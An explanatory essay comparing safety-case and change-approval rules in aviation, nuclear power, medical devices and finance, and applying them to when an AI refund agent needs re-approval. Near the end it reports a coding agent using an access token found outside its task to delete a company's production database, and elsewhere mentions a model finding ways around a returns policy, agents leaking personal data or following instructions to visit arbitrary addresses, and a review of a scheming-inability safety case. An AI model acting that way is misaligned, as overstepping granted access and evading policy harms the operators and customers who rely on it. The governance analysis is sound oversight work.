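The best-known argument against safety cases comes from the loss of a British military aircraft. On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire in flight over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and reached a hot air duct. The Nimrod had a safety case, which had been completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss.

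The review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, criticizes everyone who signed. BAE Systems, which did the first two phases of the work, left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the one that destroyed the aircraft, and gave its customer the impression that it had finished. The Ministry of Defence's project team did not read the reports carefully, and later rated the fire risk "tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off without having read any of BAE's reports. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalled that the handover and sign-off happened during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

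The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* lists several obvious errors. The safety case recorded a fire detection and suppression system in the area where the fire started, but there wasn't one. It assumed that crews used the hot duct only while starting the engines, but they used it throughout the flight. It put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours, although by 2006 the operational aircraft were having about one leak a fortnight.

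People at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, could have corrected the last two, but none of them had taken part in the safety case and very few knew it existed. The refund agent's third claim could be wrong for the same reason. A manager might write that someone reads the log every 8 hours when everyone on the night shift knows that nobody reads it on Sundays.

Haddon-Cave also blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. The people writing the safety case thought they were documenting something they already knew. A retailer could easily make the same assumption about an agent that has paid refunds for six months without a scandal, especially if the retailer writes the safety case when the agent is already running.

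This criticism is serious because it extends beyond one careless team. Haddon-Cave found that military safety cases in general had lulled people into a false sense of security. On that view, a bad safety case can be worse than none, since a signer without one at least knows they are guessing. It is also unclear how often good safety cases help. *Safety Cases*, a paper on the evidence for the method, treats it as an open question how well they meet the needs they serve and what kind of research could show it.

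### Independent challenge and shorter cases

Haddon-Cave called safety cases invaluable if people used them properly, but he recommended renaming them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the equipment was safe. He also recommended that the organisation running the equipment write its own cases, give a major role to the people who operate and maintain the equipment, and keep the cases short and easy to understand.

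The refund agent's safety case follows some of this advice. Its top claim is that the agent may lose money, but only up to a set limit. The whole argument fits on a page, and the person who reads the log could correct it. But it is short mainly because simple limits cap the harm. An agent that could change records across a bank could cause damage in many more ways, and nobody could cover them honestly in four claims. Its signer might do better to cut the agent's permissions until four claims were enough.

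People also tend to believe the safety cases they write, so someone else has to look for the flaws. Hiring an independent adviser is not enough if the adviser doesn't read the documents, as happened with the Nimrod aircraft. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a more useful approach. Google DeepMind had argued in a published safety case that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Six reviewers spent about a day a week for three months examining that case.

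The reviewers found that the safety case never defined "severe harm". They couldn't tell whether it covered the model alone or also its tools, memory and safeguards, nor how widely Google meant to use the system. They also looked for counterexamples to the case's premises. For the premise that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, they cited Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $460 million in 2012 after a faulty software release sent over four million orders to the market within 45 minutes. They also wanted the case to state how long it would remain valid and what behaviour would invalidate it.

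The review was limited because Google had little involvement in it and may hold documents that would fill some of the gaps. The reviewers also couldn't establish whether Google had used the safety case to decide on the model's release or had written it purely as research. They praised the case for setting out its argument unusually clearly. That clarity is probably why they could find so much wrong with it, and a model card would have given them much less to criticize.

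Their work took about four person-months, which would cost more than the refund agent could lose between checks. The retailer could instead give someone from its fraud team an afternoon with the page to look for a way the agent could lose more than $20,000. That person should not report to whoever wants the agent launched. They would probably ask about the second copy of the agent and the store credit within the first hour.

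The signer should see the objections as well as the safety case. Similarly, under the Military Aviation Authority's manual, those responsible for aircraft already in service should be able to explain what the last independent review found and how they dealt with it. For the refund agent, the objections could go on a second page, each with the reply and the name of the person who raised it. If that page is blank, the signer should find out whether anyone looked for objections.

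## How nuclear power, aviation, medicine and finance decide that a change needs new approval

Regulators could not approve every change to a nuclear plant or an airliner, so they write rules for which changes need prior approval and let companies make the others on their own. The company that wants a change usually applies the rules first.

| Field | Who answers first | Question | If the answer is yes |
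|---|---|---|---|
| US chemical plants | The plant's operator | Does the replacement depart from the design specification? | The operator reviews and authorises it in writing before making the change |
| US aircraft | The manufacturer | Would the change appreciably affect airworthiness? | The manufacturer sends the regulator data and shows that the change complies |
| US nuclear plants | The plant's owner | Would it do any of eight listed things? | The owner needs a licence amendment first |
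| AI medical devices in the US | The manufacturer | Does it fall outside the plan the regulator authorised? | The manufacturer applies the ordinary test, and may need a new authorisation |
| High-risk AI in the EU | The provider | Does it change the system's purpose, or affect compliance in a way the first assessment did not foresee? | The system needs a new conformity assessment |
| US government cloud services | The cloud provider | Would it transform the service? | The provider warns its government customers in advance |

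### Replacements in kind and minor changes

OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, requires chemical plants that hold large amounts of dangerous substances to review changes before making them, unless the change is a "replacement in kind", which is a replacement that satisfies the design specification. A mechanic can swap a worn valve for one that meets the same specification without a review. Before any other change, the operator must set out its technical basis, its effect on safety, any new operating procedures, how long it will last and who has to authorise it. The operator must also train the affected workers before the equipment restarts. OSHA does not approve individual changes, but its inspectors can ask to see the paperwork.

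The test is popular because a mechanic can often apply it in a minute, but the result is only as reliable as the specification. If the specification gives a gasket's size but not its material, a gasket that dissolves in the chemical inside the pipe counts as a replacement in kind. A new version of a language model can also count as one if the specification covers only the format of its inputs and outputs.

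Aircraft makers have to judge the effect of any change to a design that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified. eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates* classes a change as minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness, and as major otherwise. Minor changes can be approved by a method the FAA accepts, before it sees any data. For a major change, the manufacturer must supply the data, show that the change and the areas it affects comply with the rules, and sign a statement to that effect.

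People disagree about what "appreciable" means. When the FAA drafted guidance on the boundary in 2009, an association of parts makers complained that the draft "appeared to introduce more uncertainty", according to AIN's *FAA Rewriting AC on Type Design Changes* (2010). For companies that make certain replacement parts, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Design changes* instead defines a minor change to a part as one with no appreciable effect on "the approval basis". That test seems better, because it requires the engineer to consider the reasons for the earlier approval rather than a list of physical properties.

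The changed-product rule also determines which edition of the safety rules a changed aircraft must meet. The default is the latest edition, which may be stricter than the one in force when the FAA first certified the design. The manufacturer can use an older edition if the FAA finds that the change is not significant, that it does not affect the area in question, or that meeting the newer rule would be impractical or add little to safety. A change is automatically significant if it does not keep the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or if it invalidates the assumptions behind the original certification. Under *Changes requiring a new type certificate* in the Code of Federal Regulations, the manufacturer must apply for a new certificate if a change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate almost everything again.

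### The eight questions for a nuclear plant

A US nuclear plant has a safety analysis report, which describes the plant and explains why it can withstand various accidents. The owner updates the report as the plant changes. Under the rule 10 CFR 50.59 (eCFR, *Changes, tests, and experiments*), whether a change needs approval depends on that report.

The owner first screens the proposal to decide whether it counts as a change. It does only if it affects what a part is designed to do, how the part does it, how staff control it, or an analysis showing that it will work. The part need not appear in the report. In *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999), which explains the current rule, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives the example of a pump's bearings. If the report describes the pump but not the bearings, the owner still has to check whether new bearings would affect how the pump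 performs.

If the proposal passes that screen, the owner answers eight questions. Would the change:

1. make an accident already in the report more than minimally more frequent?
2. make an important part more than minimally more likely to malfunction?
3. make the consequences of such an accident more than minimally worse?
4. make the consequences of such a malfunction more than minimally worse?
5. create the possibility of a different type of accident?
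6. create the possibility of a malfunction with a different result?
7. exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material?
8. depart from a method of analysis that the report relied on?

The owner must get a licence amendment before making the change if any answer is yes, or if the change alters the technical specifications written into the licence. Otherwise, the owner can go ahead but must write down why no amendment was necessary and send the NRC a summary of such changes at least every 24 months.

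A change can need NRC approval without being unsafe. Until 1999 the rule called such a change an "unreviewed safety question", and the NRC dropped the term because people took the need for review to mean that the change was unsafe. An organisation approving AI agents could usefully make the same distinction, because staff may be more willing to report a change if reporting it doesn't amount to calling it dangerous.

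The old rule also required approval if a change might even slightly increase the probability or consequences of an accident. The NRC concluded that a strict reading placed a heavy burden on the industry with no clear benefit to safety, so it allowed "minimal" increases. An increase in radiation dose is minimal if it uses no more than 10% of the margin between the current calculated dose and the regulatory limit, and if the new total stays within the NRC's guideline for that type of accident, if there is one.

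In the NRC's examples, a change needs approval if it raises the calculated radiation dose from an accident by more than 10% of the gap between the current dose and the limit, so the allowed increase shrinks as the dose nears the limit. In one example, a fuel-handling accident would give someone at the site boundary a thyroid dose of 50 rem (a unit of radiation dose), against a limit of 300 and a guideline of 75. A change that raises the dose to 70 needs no approval, because the increase of 20 is less than 10% of the remaining 250. In another, the dose rises from 25 to 65. That change needs approval even though the final dose is lower, because the increase of 40 exceeds the 27.5 allowed. For control-room staff with a calculated dose of 4 rem and a limit of 5, an owner can add at most 0.1 rem without approval.

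Under the eighth question, a change in how the owner measures safety also counts as a change. The NRC worried that an owner could revise the analysis first and then make a change to the plant that passed under the revised analysis. For an AI agent, the equivalent would be a team replacing a difficult test with an easier one shortly before upgrading the model.

The NRC also has a way of handling changes that nobody proposed. If staff discover that the plant doesn't match its report, the owner can't get approval in advance but must still resolve the mismatch. If the owner resolves it by accepting the plant as found, the answers to the eight questions determine whether the NRC must agree before the owner can close the matter. A company whose supplier has altered its agent without notice is in much the same position.

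### The San Onofre steam generators

Because the owner answers the eight questions, a wrong answer can keep the regulator from reviewing a change. In 2009 and 2010, Southern California Edison replaced the steam generators at its San Onofre plant under 10 CFR 50.59, without a licence amendment. The NRC later increased its oversight because tubes in the new generators showed unusual wear after the equivalent of about 1.7 years at full power in one unit and one year in the other. The plant closed permanently in 2013.

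Members of Congress and public interest groups asked why the replacement had not needed an amendment, and the NRC Office of the Inspector General took up the question in its inquiry, *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014). According to Utility Dive, the inquiry found that more rigorous NRC oversight might have prevented the problem. A former NRC official told the investigators that an amendment review might have uncovered the design's basic flaw.

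An amendment review might have caught the problem, but this is not certain. NRC inspectors traced much of the trouble to the supplier's computer model, which had underestimated how fast steam would flow past the tubes, and reviewers who accepted the model's results could have missed the flaw too. Still, nobody outside the project had to look as closely as an amendment would have required. The NRC kept the rule and worked to improve how people applied it. *Continuing to Learn the Lessons of San Onofre* (NRC, 2015) describes work on clearer guidance and more training for the agency's own reviewers.

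### Approving changes in advance

US manufacturers normally need a new authorisation if a change could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Retraining a diagnostic model could easily do that, so treating each update to an AI device separately would create a lot of paperwork. In December 2022 Congress allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without asking the FDA to authorise each one.

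In a plan's three parts, the manufacturer describes the intended changes, explains how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Suppose a company sells software that detects strokes on brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from additional makes of scanner, provided the new version still detects at least 95% of strokes in a fixed set of scans. If a retrained version detects 93%, the company can't release it under the plan. Detecting tumours as well would fall outside the plan, because the FDA expects planned changes to stay within the device's intended use.

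This moves much of the regulator's work to the start, before anyone knows exactly what the new version will be like. The FDA approves a range of changes and a test for each, so a weak test could let through a series of bad updates. In its guidance, the agency asks for a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify, so a plan to "improve the model" would be too vague.

The EU's AI Act uses a similar idea for high-risk systems, which include AI for hiring or credit scoring. A provider must carry out a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". A change is substantial if it alters the purpose that the provider assessed, or if it affects compliance and the provider did not foresee it in the first assessment. Systems that keep learning after release can change without a new assessment if the provider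 set out those changes in advance in the technical documentation. A customer who substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system takes on the provider's duties.

Under the Act's original timetable, these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as lifts. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the two dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A refund agent isn't on the high-risk list, so a retailer would be applying the test voluntarily.

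*Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, an NRC proposal, would do something similar for methods of analysis. It would let owners change some methods without prior review once the NRC had approved their programmes for showing that their computer models are accurate. The NRC argues that the eighth question discourages owners from replacing old methods with better ones. The proposal would also let owners answer the first two questions with numerical estimates of risk, such as the change in how often the reactor core is likely to be damaged. They would still have to preserve safety margins and backup protections.

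The case for better methods is strong, but the owner would gain some control over how its own changes are measured, which the eighth question was meant to prevent. Much would depend on how strictly the NRC judged each programme. Public comments were due by 31 August, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026). The proposal is part of a wider overhaul under a presidential order. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) reported in late October that the first major change to reactor rules the NRC finalised under that order was a different one.

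### Cloud services and bank models

FedRAMP, the programme that vets cloud services for US government agencies, used to require a provider to get a government customer's approval before any significant change. Slow approvals could delay even security improvements. Under rules FedRAMP introduced in 2025, providers can give notice of most changes instead of asking permission.

The provider classifies its own changes. Routine changes, such as ordinary patches, need no notice. For an "adaptive" change, the provider notifies customers within ten business days of finishing. For a "transformative" change, it notifies them at least 30 business days before starting, and again with final plans at least ten business days before starting. Where feasible, it must let customers opt out. Only a change to the service's security category requires new approval.

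In FedRAMP's examples, adding a model to an AI service that agencies already use is an adaptive change, provided it doesn't expose government data to a new service. Adding an AI feature that uses government data in a new way is transformative. That distinction suits a programme concerned with protecting data, but it would be a poor guide to an agent's behaviour. A new model could handle the same data and make much worse decisions with it, and customers might not hear about the change until two weeks later.

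US banks have worked with a broader idea of change. In guidance issued in 2011, regulators expected banks to validate a model again after a material change and to review it at least once a year. *Agent Risk Management*, a blog post, reports that the regulators replaced this guidance in April 2026 and left generative AI and AI agents out of the new version because they are novel and changing quickly. The post argues that each bank must therefore set its own standards and thresholds and show that an informed outsider would find them reasonable. That seems right, since a bank is still responsible for an agent that the guidance excludes.

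For the models it covers, the revised guidance still expects a bank to check whether they perform as intended when the bank's products, clients, data or markets change. This catches changes that the nuclear definition leaves out, such as customers learning how to talk a refund agent into paying. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* likewise lists human behaviour and the scope of the task among the factors that can change a system's risk after deployment.

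The blog post also argues that organisations should spend less effort certifying an agent as safe and more on keeping it within acceptable limits as it changes and fails. Monitoring is necessary, but someone still has to decide in advance which results will reduce the agent's authority or stop it. The post makes the same point when it calls monitoring without consequences "theatre".

### How the 737 MAX outgrew its safety assessment

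Boeing developed the 737 MAX as a change to an existing aircraft, the 737, which the FAA had first certified in 1967. The new model's engines were larger and mounted further forward, which made the controls feel too light in some steep, high-speed turns as the aircraft approached a stall. To correct this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

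In the original design, MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees each time it activated. It activated only when both the g-force and the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, were high. During flight tests in 2016, Boeing found a similar handling problem at low speed and extended MCAS to deal with it. The tail has less effect at low speed, so Boeing raised the limit there to 2.5 degrees. The low-speed manoeuvres didn't produce high g-forces, so Boeing removed the g-force condition. A high reading from one angle-of-attack sensor was now enough to activate the system.

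Boeing reassessed the hazard and kept its earlier rating of "major", two grades below "catastrophic". The rating relied on pilots recognising the problem and responding quickly. In 2019 the National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had used a simulator to test how pilots responded to an unwanted MCAS activation, but had not simulated the sensor failure that could cause one, along with the other cockpit warnings that failure would set off.

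According to the US transportation department's inspector general, Boeing did not send the FAA certification documents detailing the larger change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers did not, nor did the officials deciding how much approval work to delegate to Boeing. Boeing had presented MCAS as a modification of an existing system that would rarely activate, so it had initially attracted little attention. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017.

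On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with an angle-of-attack sensor that read 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, the pilots pulled it back up, and seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. This happened more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. Boeing had assessed a single push of 0.6 degrees, but the crew faced repeated pushes of up to 2.5 degrees.

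After the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for dealing with the fault, and Boeing began work on new software. An internal FAA analysis that December estimated that, without a fix, there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The aircraft kept flying. On 10 March 2019 a second 737 MAX, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, crashed after another false sensor reading, killing all 157 people on board. Regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft. The FAA let it return in November 2020, after Boeing had changed MCAS to compare two sensors, activate only once for each event and never overpower the pilots. (The prosecution that followed concerned what Boeing had told the FAA.)

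The FAA's definition of a major change already covered operational characteristics, so a stricter definition seems unnecessary. The 2016 revision took little engineering and added no weight or new parts, but a fourfold increase in control over the tail would be hard to call minor. Asking whether the revision changed any assumption behind the safety assessment would have caught it, because the 0.6-degree limit was one of those assumptions. A range approved in advance that stopped at 0.6 degrees would also have caught it.

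But those questions apply to a design that is already approved, and in 2016 the approval was still in progress. The design changed after the assessment but before the FAA approved the aircraft. Congress addressed this in December 2020 by requiring the FAA to set several points during certification at which it checks whether a system has changed enough to count as new or unusual. The signer of an AI agent could face the same problem if the test results in the file came from an earlier version.

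The inquiries also criticised how narrowly the FAA looked at changes. In 2019, a panel of experts from ten aviation authorities recommended that the changed-product rule require every change to be evaluated from the perspective of the whole aircraft. Boeing had also received an exception from parts of a newer rule on cockpit warnings. Each decision had its reasons, but pilots faced their combined effect when a single faulty sensor moved the tail and set off a confusing mix of alerts.

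### When small changes add up

Under the nuclear rule's 10% allowance, an owner could avoid approval by splitting a large change into smaller ones. Suppose an accident has a calculated dose of 25 rem, with a limit of 300 and no lower guideline. Raising the dose to 75 in one step would need approval, because the largest increase that counts as minimal is 27.5, or 10% of the remaining margin. But the owner could first raise it to 52.5, which leaves a margin of 247.5, and then add another 24.75 to reach 77.25. After seven changes of the largest permitted size, none of which needs an amendment, the dose would be about 168 rem and more than half the original margin would be gone.

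This works because the NRC wants owners to judge each change against the current plant rather than the plant as first licensed. A comparison with the original plant could miss how a new change interacts with an earlier one. The dose can also never pass the limit without review, and the owner's regular reports let the NRC see the sequence of changes. But the margin could shrink even if nobody meant to evade review, for example if seven teams each made one reasonable change.

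Combining changes creates the opposite problem. The NRC was concerned that if an owner assessed several changes together, one that improved safety could hide another that reduced it. The industry replied that some changes only make sense together, as when a modified pump needs a new operating procedure. The NRC accepted much of that argument and left the details to guidance. A sensible reading is that changes belong in one assessment if none of them would work without the others, not just because they share a release date.

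Aviation and medical device rules both address changes that accumulate over time. In deciding whether a change is significant, the FAA must consider it alongside all relevant earlier design changes, and *AC 21 101 1B* (2022), the FAA's guidance on this rule, has a section on the cumulative effects of changes made in sequence. The 737 MAX suggests that this duty doesn't guarantee that anyone will understand the changes as a whole. The law on medical devices is more concrete. Many devices reach the US market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an earlier one. If that earlier device has been changed under a predetermined plan, the manufacturer must use the version from before those changes for the comparison, so a long series of updates can't gradually become the new standard.

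Each test also has its own weaknesses. Judging a change by its size makes a short edit look harmless, even if it removes a safeguard. Asking how the change affects the safety argument catches that edit, but only if the argument's assumptions are written down, and only someone who understands the argument can answer. Asking whether anyone foresaw the change is quick once a plan exists, but it rewards the company for writing a broad plan. It can also send a harmless change that nobody foresaw for review, though the EU avoids most of these reviews by also asking whether the change affects compliance.

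A review of a change should start with the safety argument, because it explains why someone approved the system. Pre-approved ranges can then save the signer from reviewing similar updates every week. Each new version should be compared with the version now running, to show what the latest change did, and with the version a person last approved, to show how far the system has moved since anyone accepted its risk. A limit on that total movement would send a seventh small change to the signer if it took the system past the limit, even if the previous six had passed.

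## Which changes to an AI agent should trigger re-approval

To compare two versions of its refund agent, the retailer has to know which changes to look for. Some increase the agent's capability, and others increase its authority. A few leave the agent itself unchanged but let its mistakes continue for longer.

### Eight kinds of change

A new model mainly changes capability. It may understand customers better, but it may also find ways around the returns policy that the old model missed, as happened in Anthropic's airline test. If the retailer replaces the model, its release records will show the change. An unannounced update by the supplier is harder to spot, so the retailer could send the same test orders every day to a copy of the agent that can't pay real money, and investigate any change in the answers. Other agents may need the same checks. The World Economic Forum points out that many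 of a company's agents may share one model, so a single flaw can reach all of them at once.

New instructions can change the agent's autonomy. Software can show exactly which words changed, but the effect of the edit is much harder to predict.

A new tool expands what an agent can do. Rewording a tool's description can also affect which tool the agent chooses, because the model uses the descriptions to decide. Software can check the descriptions for changes every day, but if a supplier changes a tool's code without changing its description, only a test that uses the tool will reveal the change. Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, one of IMDA's case studies, has a trust check for each newly connected tool server.

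Wider permissions are the clearest increase in an agent's authority, and they usually appear in the permission settings. But people can also approve more than they intended. For example, a CodeBuddy user may have given standing permission for a command that fetches documentation. If the agent later proposes a similar command that also writes a file, the system can prompt the user for approval again.

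An agent with persistent memory keeps information from one session to the next. Some agents also save procedures that worked before as learned skills. Either can make an agent behave differently in its third month than in its first, even if nobody has released a new version. The refund agent might note that customers who mention a lawyer calm down after a quick refund, and start refunding them without checking the delivery date. Turning memory on should need approval. After that, the retailer could run its test orders once with the memory empty and once with its current contents, and investigate any difference.

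Some agents can create sub-agents to do parts of a job. Surapani and colleagues warn that these may have hidden prompts and their own memories and credentials, so a signer could approve one agent and get twelve with different access. The World Economic Forum wants the design to limit how many agents another agent can create. To check that the limit works, the retailer needs a log that identifies each sub-agent separately.

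Human checking can decline because a manager decides to check less often or because reviewers lose interest. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers overrule an agent and how quickly they respond. If the person who reads the refund log now spends three minutes on it instead of 20, the signer is relying on a check that has largely stopped.

New users, new data or a new country can raise the risk even if the agent stays the same. Stability Solutions, a blockchain company in IMDA's case studies, gives its internal agents as much company information as it can. When it built an agent for outsiders to talk to, it restricted that agent to a special dataset and had staff vet the outsiders' messages. Another company, Cyber Sierra, found that its agent for filling in security questionnaires made mistakes when the document store contained expired policies. Changes like these often begin as business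 decisions and don't show up in the agent's settings, so whenever the retailer enters a new country or starts selling a new kind of product, it would have to ask whether the agent needs re-approval.

### What the published lists would reopen

Version 1.5 of IMDA's framework, from May 2026, recommends four types of trigger for a change review. Technical triggers include model updates and modified tools, and environmental triggers include a new business context. Performance triggers cover odd behaviour and worsening results, and regulatory triggers cover new compliance requirements.

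The framework sorts changes into three classes. Minor changes, such as prompt refinements, may get a lighter review. Material changes, such as model updates or adjustments to autonomy, may require a full governance review. Critical changes, which affect high-stakes decisions, may require an immediate new risk assessment. The classes overlap, since a prompt refinement to an agent that decides on loans could be both minor and critical. The sensible reading is that the higher class applies in such cases.

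The World Economic Forum proposes re-authorising an agent after a change to its scope, context, tools or authority, after an incident, when its behaviour drifts, or when its risk tier changes. For new models and edited prompts, which are not on that list, a team has to check whether the change affects the agent's scope, authority, controls or evaluation requirements, and a person has to review the update before it is deployed.

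Feng and colleagues propose a stricter rule. Their proposed autonomy certificate applies to an agent with a particular model, prompts and tools, working in a particular environment. If any of these changes, the developer has to renew the certificate by repeating the original procedure, though a minor update may go faster. Their example is a new tool that can alter a database, which creates new situations in which the agent might need a person's approval.

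Amazon Web Services is more permissive in *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows*, its advice to companies that run agents. The advice sorts changes into three tiers and requires human approval only for the upper two.

| Change | IMDA | World Economic Forum | Feng and colleagues | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model | Material, so possibly a full review | Re-authorise if it affects scope, authority, controls or evaluation | Renew | Several people approve, including the business owner |
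| Edited prompt | Minor, so possibly a lighter review | Same question as for a new model | Renew, perhaps by a faster route | Automated tests for minor wording, plus peer review for structure |
| New tool | Review, with no set class | Re-authorise | Renew | Peer review, or several approvers for a new category of tool |
| More autonomy | Material | Re-authorise on new evidence | Get a certificate for the higher level | Several people approve |
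| New setting | Review | Re-authorise | Renew | Not listed |
| Incident or worse results | Review | Re-authorise | Not listed | Return to the earlier version automatically if quality drops too far |

Certavixx Technologies submitted *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators. The paper's list of triggers adds incidents at a shared provider. If another shop's refund agent went badly wrong on the same supplier's model, the retailer would reassess its own agent. This seems a useful addition that takes little effort.

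Certavixx Technologies also argues that scheduled reviews are too slow for a model that changes overnight and wasteful for an agent that hasn't changed. That is a good argument against relying on them alone, but the World Economic Forum keeps both scheduled reviews and triggers. Triggers catch only what someone thought to watch for, and a yearly review might find the rest.

None of the five lists explicitly includes memory or the ability to create sub-agents as a trigger, although some of the broader categories could cover both. A retailer that copies one of the lists should add them.

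### Whether a prompt change is minor

IMDA has a reasonable case for recommending a lighter review of prompt changes that are only "refinements". A team may edit its agent's prompt several times a week, mostly to fix a typo or clarify a sentence, and a full governance review each time would discourage useful corrections.

The framework classes prompt edits as minor and changes to an agent's autonomy as material, but it also treats instructions as one of the main things that determine autonomy. Replacing a returns procedure with "use your judgement" would therefore fit both classes, and a busy team will be tempted to label it minor.

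Small edits can also have large effects, as happened with the one-line change to Claude Code's system prompt and the reworded airline policy. Neither case shows how often small edits matter, and most small edits probably don't.

AWS separates minor wording changes from changes to a prompt's structure. But adding "keep customers happy" to a prompt could lead the agent to pay more refunds, even though it's only three words and leaves the structure alone. AWS describes its lowest tier as edits that can't materially alter the agent's behaviour, and a team often can't know whether an edit fits that description until it has run the tests.

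Whether a prompt edit needs a new signature depends mostly on what the retailer relies on the prompt to do. If a limit appears only in the prompt, deleting one sentence removes it, so the team should treat that sentence as a safeguard. The signer should therefore see any edit that loosens a limit that code doesn't enforce, or that lets the agent make a decision that a set procedure used to make. Other edits can go ahead without a signature if the test results stay within a range the signer has already accepted.

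### Six changes to the refund agent

For the refund agent, part of the decision is arithmetic:

exposure = refund cap × hourly rate × hours until checked × number of copies

The approved agent has an exposure of $50 × 40 × 8 × 1 = $16,000, which is under the $20,000 limit in its safety case. The table shows six changes, each applied separately to the approved agent.

| Change | Exposure | What the signer needs |
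|---|---|---|
| Raise the cap to $500 | $500 × 40 × 8 × 1 = $160,000 | A reason to accept ten times the loss |
| Check the log every 24 hours | $50 × 40 × 24 × 1 = $48,000 | A reason to accept three times the loss |
| Run ten copies | $50 × 40 × 8 × 10 = $160,000 | Proof of a shared limit, or a reason to accept the loss |
| Upgrade the model | $16,000 | Results for both models on the same requests |
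| Rewrite the prompt | $16,000 | The same comparison, plus attempts to break each old rule |
| Add an email tool | $16,000, plus harm that the formula leaves out | Tests for leaks, trickery and unauthorised promises |

The reduction from three daily checks to one every 24 hours is the easiest change to miss, because the agent's model, prompt, tools and permissions stay the same and the operations manager who made the change may think of it as a staffing decision. AWS similarly puts adjustments to logging in its lowest tier, although a poorer log can cost the retailer as much as a higher cap.

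Ten copies raise the exposure to $160,000 only if each has its own limit of 40 refunds an hour. If they share one limit, the exposure stays at $16,000. Whether adding copies for Christmas needs a new signature therefore depends on whether an engineer chose to count refunds per copy or across all copies. Sub-agents make the problem worse, because the calculated exposure has no upper bound unless their number is limited.

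The factors also multiply, so two changes that each stay under the limit can exceed it together. Raising the cap to $60 gives an exposure of $19,200, and moving the checks to every nine hours gives $18,000. Making both changes gives $21,600. The payments team and the operations team could each correctly show that their own change kept the agent under $20,000. Someone has to calculate the exposure with every pending change included.

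A model upgrade leaves the result at $16,000 because the formula already assumes that every refund is wrong. It doesn't measure losses from ordinary mistakes. At full load the agent pays 960 refunds a day. If each is for $50 and 1% are wrong, the retailer loses about $175,000 a year. If the new model gets 3% wrong, the loss is about $526,000, even if no single day comes near the limit.

To find out, the retailer should run both models on many past requests for which it knows the right answer. In about a fifth of tests with 100 requests, a model that gets 3% wrong will make at most one mistake and look as good as the old one. In a test with 1,000 requests, it should make about 30 mistakes where the old model makes about 10, and chance is unlikely to hide a gap that large. IMDA also recommends repeating tests, since an agent may answer the same request differently each time. The retailer should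 also run a new drill for the log reader.

To test a rewritten prompt, the retailer can run the same 1,000 requests on the same model, so that any large difference comes from the prompt. It should add borderline cases, such as a return on day 30 and one on day 31 of a 30-day window. Someone should also list every prohibition in the old prompt and try to get the new version to break each one. Prompts accumulate sentences added after complaints, and the person rewriting the prompt may not know what they were for.

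The email tool needs a different kind of test because the agent already reads messages from strangers and looks up orders. Before, a stranger who tricked the agent might have gotten a $50 refund. Once it can also send email, a stranger could try to trick it into emailing out another customer's address.

These are realistic failures. IMDA describes tests by Google and the Singapore government of agents that use a web browser. An agent filling in applications for social assistance often included personal details that the application didn't need. In some runs, an agent also visited arbitrary web addresses when instructed to. Knovel Engineering, a consultancy, tested a property company's agent for leaks by logging in to seven accounts and asking indirectly about parts of the business that each account wasn't allowed to see. The retailer could run a similar test with invented customers.

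It could also make the tool less dangerous. If the tool can send messages only to the address on the order, and only a few dozen an hour, there is much less to test. The signer would still have to decide what the agent may promise. The World Economic Forum separates permission to speak for an organisation from permission to commit it to something, and an agent with email can easily commit the organisation when it only has permission to speak for it.

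### Authority that nobody granted

On 24 April 2026 a Cursor coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms. The agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it found a mismatch in its credentials. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider.

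The agent needed an access token to do that, so it looked for one. Jer Crane, PocketOS's founder, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could also delete data. The deletion took nine seconds. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) reports that the volume had the same name in the staging and live environments. When Crane asked the agent to explain, it said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging.

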